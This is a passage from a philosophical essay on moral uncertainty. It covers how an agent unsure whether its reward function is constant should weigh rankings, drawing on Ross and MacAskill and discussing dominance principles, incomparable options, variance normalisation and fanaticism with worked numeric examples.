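Nihilism may not correspond to a constant reward. Ross distinguishes the view that all options are equally good from the view that no option has any value and no two options are even equal. With a constant reward, the agent can calculate 0.01 × 0.8 + 0.99 × 0.5. If the second view provides no number to replace 0.5, the expression is undefined.

MacAskill (2013) points out in *The Infectiousness of Nihilism* that any positive credence in nihilism would leave every option without an expected value. Ross's argument avoids this problem by using a dominance principle instead of expected values. The principle is that one should choose x over y if some theories favour x over y and none favours y over x.

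MacAskill objects that this principle can lead to a cycle. Suppose one theory ranks x above y, another ranks y above z, and a third ranks z above x, and none compares any other pair. The principle then recommends x over y, y over z and z over x.

The principle can also give too much weight to an improbable theory. Suppose that on a theory with 1% credence, x is slightly better than y and y is slightly better than z. On another theory, with 99% credence, z is far better than x, but y cannot be compared with either. The principle recommends x over y and y over z. Unless cyclic preferences are allowed, the agent then cannot prefer z to x, even though it has 99% credence in a theory on which z is far better.

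These objections do not affect the case of a constant reward. If every theory either favours x or rates x and y equally, choosing x is safe, and expected values give the same answer. A reward function assigns a number to every state by definition, so an agent unsure whether its reward ranks the states or is constant does not face the problem of missing values.

MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, consider how to handle views that leave options incomparable. One approach is to fill in the missing values in every consistent way and recommend an option only if it comes out best every time. In their example, a person has 99.99% credence in utilitarianism, which values saving a hundred lives at 1,000,000 and preventing someone else's headache at 1. The remaining 0.01% goes to a view that cannot compare benefits to different people. If a completion of that view values preventing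 the headache at a trillion, 0.01% of that is 100 million, and preventing the headache comes out best. Another completion favours saving the lives, so the method recommends neither.

Their solution is to rescale each completion so that its values have the same variance as those of the other theory. A completion with 0.01% credence then cannot outweigh utilitarianism. This works when the troublesome view is improbable, but it would not help an agent with 99% credence in nihilism. One completion of nihilism reverses the agent's ranking, and with equal variance and 99% credence, it would easily outweigh the theory that has the remaining 1%.

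MacAskill has also suggested first asking which options each theory permits, then combining the answers. Nihilism permits everything, so the remaining 1% of credence determines the choice. This restores Ross's conclusion by treating the absence of value as if it were a tie. The calculation with a constant does not show whether that is legitimate, which is a question about rational choice.

### Acting on tiny probabilities

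It may also seem wrong for a credence of 1%, or of one in a million, to determine everything an agent does. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord discuss this worry under the name "fanaticism". In their example, Doug can save ten lives by telling a lie. He has 99% credence in utilitarianism, on which lying is better by 9.99, and 1% in an absolutist view on which lying is infinitely wrong. The expected value of lying is minus infinity, so if Doug maximizes expected value, he should let ten people die because of a view he thinks is almost certainly false.

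Ross considered either accepting the conclusion or denying that a reasonable person would give such a theory more than an infinitesimal credence. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord reject both replies. They reject the first because Doug should also give some credence to the view that failing to save the lives is infinitely wrong, and then neither option has a well-defined expected value. They reject the second because zero credence would mean that no evidence could ever change his mind, and even an infinitesimal credence seems overconfident when serious philosophers have held absolutist views. They argue that uncertainty about ordinary facts raises the same difficulty, and that neither case has a wholly satisfactory solution.

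Some agents might treat any probability below a cut-off, such as one in a million, as zero. Such an agent would be indifferent if the ranking's probability fell below the cut-off. But the rule is harder to justify here than in Doug's case, because Doug would give up ten lives that almost certainly matter, whereas an agent that acts on an improbable ranking gives up nothing if the constant view is correct.

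Fanaticism becomes a problem when improbable rankings compete. Suppose an agent has 99% credence in a constant reward function, 0.9% in a theory on which S is better than A by 0.2, and 0.1% in a theory on which A is better than S by 100. The constant function favours neither option. The expected advantage is 0.0018 for S from one theory and 0.1 for A from the other, so the least probable theory determines the choice. It would also determine the choice if the agent were certain that something mattered and split its credence 90% to 10% between the two rankings.
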